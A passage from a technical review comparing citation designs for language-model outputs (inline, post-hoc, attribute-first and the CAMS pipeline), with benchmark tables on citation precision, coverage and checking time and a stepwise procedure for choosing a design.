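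1. A language model extracts single claims from each article, each with a word-for-word quotation that a program then locates.
2. The program merges claims that mean the same thing and flags those that conflict.
3. A small trained model scores the merged claims, and the program selects the best without repeating itself.
4. The language model writes sentences that end with the labels of the claims they use.
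5. An entailment model checks each sentence, and the program repairs or drops the ones that fail.

Three graduate students who were not involved in building the systems then checked 255 claims from each.

| System | Calls per summary | Seconds to write | Seconds for a person to check a claim | Claims fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | 1 | 10 | 31 | 68 |
| Attribute-first | 3 | 28 | 14 | 82 |
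| CAMS | 7–14 | 75 | 9 | 89 |

Guan puts the cost of attribute-first generation at 2.5 times that of inline citation. His token counts imply a slightly higher ratio, since attribute-first generation used 3 times as many input tokens and 2.9 times as many output tokens.

Attribute-first generation took 18 seconds longer to write a summary but saved readers 17 seconds on each claim they checked, so checking one claim roughly makes up for the delay. CAMS took another 47 seconds and saved only 5 more per claim, so a reader has to check more than nine claims to make up for the extra delay. A developer may value a reader's time far more than a computer's, but readers who never check a claim wait longer for an answer without saving any time.

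The support figures seem to contradict Slobodkin and colleagues' original experiment, in which attribute-first summaries were less well supported. The most likely reason is that the inline citations in that experiment pointed to whole documents, which are more likely to contain the claim somewhere. Guan's inline citations pointed to passages of about 95 tokens, and his annotators could not open the rest of the article. He was also testing his own system, on one dataset of English news.

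### Citing in one pass or afterwards

The most direct comparison of inline and post-hoc citation so far is by Saxena and colleagues, who presented it at a workshop in December 2025. They used four datasets: ALCE, LongBench-Cite, REASONS (scientific writing) and FEVER (fact-checking).

In the simple versions, a search supplies evidence and the model cites it while writing (inline) or afterwards (post-hoc). The advanced inline method adds step-by-step reasoning, and the advanced post-hoc method is the check-and-rewrite system of Li, Li and colleagues. Each cell lists correctness (the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall) and then coverage (the share of reference citations included), both in percent.

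| Dataset | Simple inline | Simple post-hoc | Advanced inline | Advanced post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32 / 34 | 34 / 62 | 21 / 37 | 42 / 75 |
| LongBench-Cite | 17 / 58 | 9 / 78 | 12 / 65 | 12 / 78 |
| REASONS | 28 / 80 | 27 / 81 | 27 / 97 | 26 / 99 |
| FEVER | 77 / 70 | 67 / 75 | 94 / 27 | 77 / 74 |

The paper's text gives 75% for the last correctness figure, but its table gives 77%, which matches the precision and recall it reports.

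Saxena and colleagues conclude that post-hoc citation covers more sources while inline citation is more precise, and they recommend trying post-hoc methods first in high-stakes work. The most striking evidence for this trade-off, the advanced inline result on FEVER, comes from a single method. The simple inline version reached 77% and 70%, so it sacrificed little coverage.

The simple versions of inline and post-hoc citation are the better test of when to add citations because they differ less in other ways. Post-hoc citation had higher coverage on all four datasets, but the margin was wide only on ALCE and LongBench-Cite. Inline citation had higher correctness on three datasets, though by just one point on REASONS, and was also faster on three. The paper's finding that advanced inline methods are slow is based largely on the step-by-step method, which took 17 seconds per ALCE question, compared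 with 6.5 for the simple inline version.

The human ratings also favoured post-hoc citation, but they don't show that a good post-hoc system beats a good inline one. They are averages over all the methods in each group, including weak ones that cited without any search, and the two groups used slightly different datasets.

The comparison has other limits:

- The 8-billion-parameter Llama model behind these results is small, and a larger one may follow citation instructions much better.
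- Saxena and colleagues had to adapt every dataset, since two were designed for inline citation and two for post-hoc. On FEVER, for example, the inline methods wrote the statement themselves, while the post-hoc methods received it ready-made.
- A post-hoc method without any search scored 88% for correctness on ALCE, with perfect precision. Adding a search lowered this to 34%. The paper doesn't explain the result, which makes the other ALCE figures harder to trust.
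- None of the tests included RARR, attribute-first generation, WebGPT or LaMDA.

Newer comparisons disagree about whether it is better to add citations while writing an answer or afterward. *CAGE* lists citation F1 scores of 75 for basic inline citation and 4 and 18 for two post-hoc methods, all on ASQA with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In both post-hoc methods, which follow the ALCE approach, the model answers from memory and a program then looks for matching passages. Saxena and colleagues' strongest post-hoc system could search repeatedly and rewrite the answer.

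Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a method that writes an answer first and then searches the supplied documents for supporting sentences. On ASQA, its passages matched the correct evidence better than those of any method that cited while writing, scoring 75 out of 100 against 62 for the best of the others. On biomedical questions it scored 17, while ReClaim, which copies each passage before writing the claim, scored 44. ASQA questions in this test came with only 1.6 documents on average, so the search had few chances to pick the wrong one, while the biomedical questions came with five.

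Guan's experiment best isolates the effect of when citations are added. He kept the extracted claims, the selection and the writing model the same, and changed only whether the model wrote the claim labels with the text or a program assigned them afterwards. Citation precision was 84 when the model wrote the labels and 79 when the program assigned them, which Guan calls close. The clearer difference was that 11% of the sentences labelled afterwards had no citation, because no claim matched them well enough. Ordinary post-hoc systems would probably do worse, since they don't start with a list of claims extracted from the sources.

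Post-hoc citation is evidently too broad a category to rank against inline citation. The quality of the search and whether the system may change the text matter at least as much as when it adds the citations. Schreieder and colleagues found that the whole field lacks common benchmarks, so comparing scores from separate papers won't show which approach is better either.

### Planning the evidence with larger models

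*CAGE* is the most useful recent test of whether stronger models still benefit from deciding on the evidence before writing. The table compares a larger model's results when it writes from a 9-billion-parameter model's map with its results when it answers and cites directly. The answer score reflects correct answers to answerable questions, and falls if the system declines to answer them.

| Dataset and writing model | Citation F1, direct → with map | Answer score, direct → with map |
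|---|---|---|
| ASQA, GPT-5.5 | 70.7 → 92.3 | 66.2 → 61.4 |
| ASQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 → 94.5 | 70.5 → 65.3 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-5.5 | 49.8 → 89.2 | 46.7 → 32.9 |
| ExpertQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.8 → 90.9 | 47.7 → 36.7 |

The citations improved greatly, but the answers got worse, especially on ExpertQA's specialist questions. The map probably caused part of this decline, since it failed to preserve supporting evidence in about 15% of cases.

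Another experiment in the paper suggests that assigning evidence to each point helps more than only filtering the documents. When the researchers removed the links between documents and answer points but kept the same documents, a small writing model's overall score on ASQA fell from 69.9 to 52.6. This score averages answer quality, refusals and citation F1. The result supports the extra planning in attribute-first generation over WebGPT's loose collection of extracts, although the experiment tested neither system.

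### A decision procedure

No experiment has compared all five designs on the same questions, so the procedure below combines measured results with judgement. Developers can follow its steps in order.

1. *If there is existing text to keep, edit it.* RARR's procedure suits this job. If the text is sound and only its citations are wrong, changing the citations alone is cheaper and safer. Either way, the system should mark or remove any claims that remain unsupported.
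2. *If the answer needs the open web, search from the question.* A browsing agent that stores exact quotations, as WebGPT does, is a better start than a draft from memory, which narrows the search. LaMDA's order makes more sense in casual conversation, where many replies need no source. A developer with a fixed collection of documents can skip browsing altogether.
3. *If readers will check claims closely, select exact spans first.* Attribute-first generation suits legal, medical or editorial review of a fixed set of documents. The interface should highlight each span within its paragraph. If readers mostly want a quick answer and seldom check, inline citation is the better default.
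4. *If retraining is possible, choose the training to fit the problem.* A small open model that cites badly can improve a great deal from examples of well-cited answers. Training an agent to browse is a much larger project, and worthwhile mainly for a developer who can also pay for reliable grading. Without access to the model's weights, the choices are prompting, a provider's citation interface, or a separate planning model like the one in *CAGE*.
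5. *If time is short, use one inline pass.* A program can check almost instantly that every cited passage exists. Support checks can run later on a sample of answers, which won't protect the first readers but will show whether the system needs a slower design.

The situations can conflict. For instance, a medical assistant that must answer in a few seconds could use inline citation for its first answer while a slower check runs in the background. Anything that affects treatment should wait for that check.

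### When to combine designs

For research reports, the most natural combination is to browse as WebGPT does, then assign the collected quotations to sentences before writing them, as in attribute-first generation. Browsing finds evidence that no fixed collection contains, and planning the sentences around quotations prevents the writer from attaching quotations to sentences they only loosely support.

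A support check after writing also helps, but how much depends on the output being checked. Guan ran the same checker on each system's output. When a sentence failed, the checker searched for a better citation and removed the sentence if it found none.

| Text checked | Citation precision, before → after | Citation recall, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | 59 → 64 | 70 → 53 |
| Attribute-first | 76 → 77 | 78 → 63 |
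| CAMS without its own check | 77 → 84 | 82 → 81 |

For inline summaries, the checker raised precision by five points but lowered recall by 17, and the summaries covered noticeably less of the articles. Guan's explanation is that most citation failures in CAMS can be repaired by citing another extracted claim, while failures in the other systems mostly lead to deletion. The checker was part of his own design, which may have helped CAMS. A developer who adds such a filter to an inline system should measure how much correct content it removes. Sending the failed sentences to an editor like RARR, with a new search, may save some of them.

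CAMS handles disagreement between sources by flagging conflicting claims before it writes. None of the five basic designs has a dedicated step for reporting such conflicts. On 245 news stories with known disagreements, CAMS summaries gave both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for attribute-first generation and 18% for inline citation. A developer can add this step to any design that collects evidence before writing. A design that starts from a draft would have to search for disagreement deliberately.
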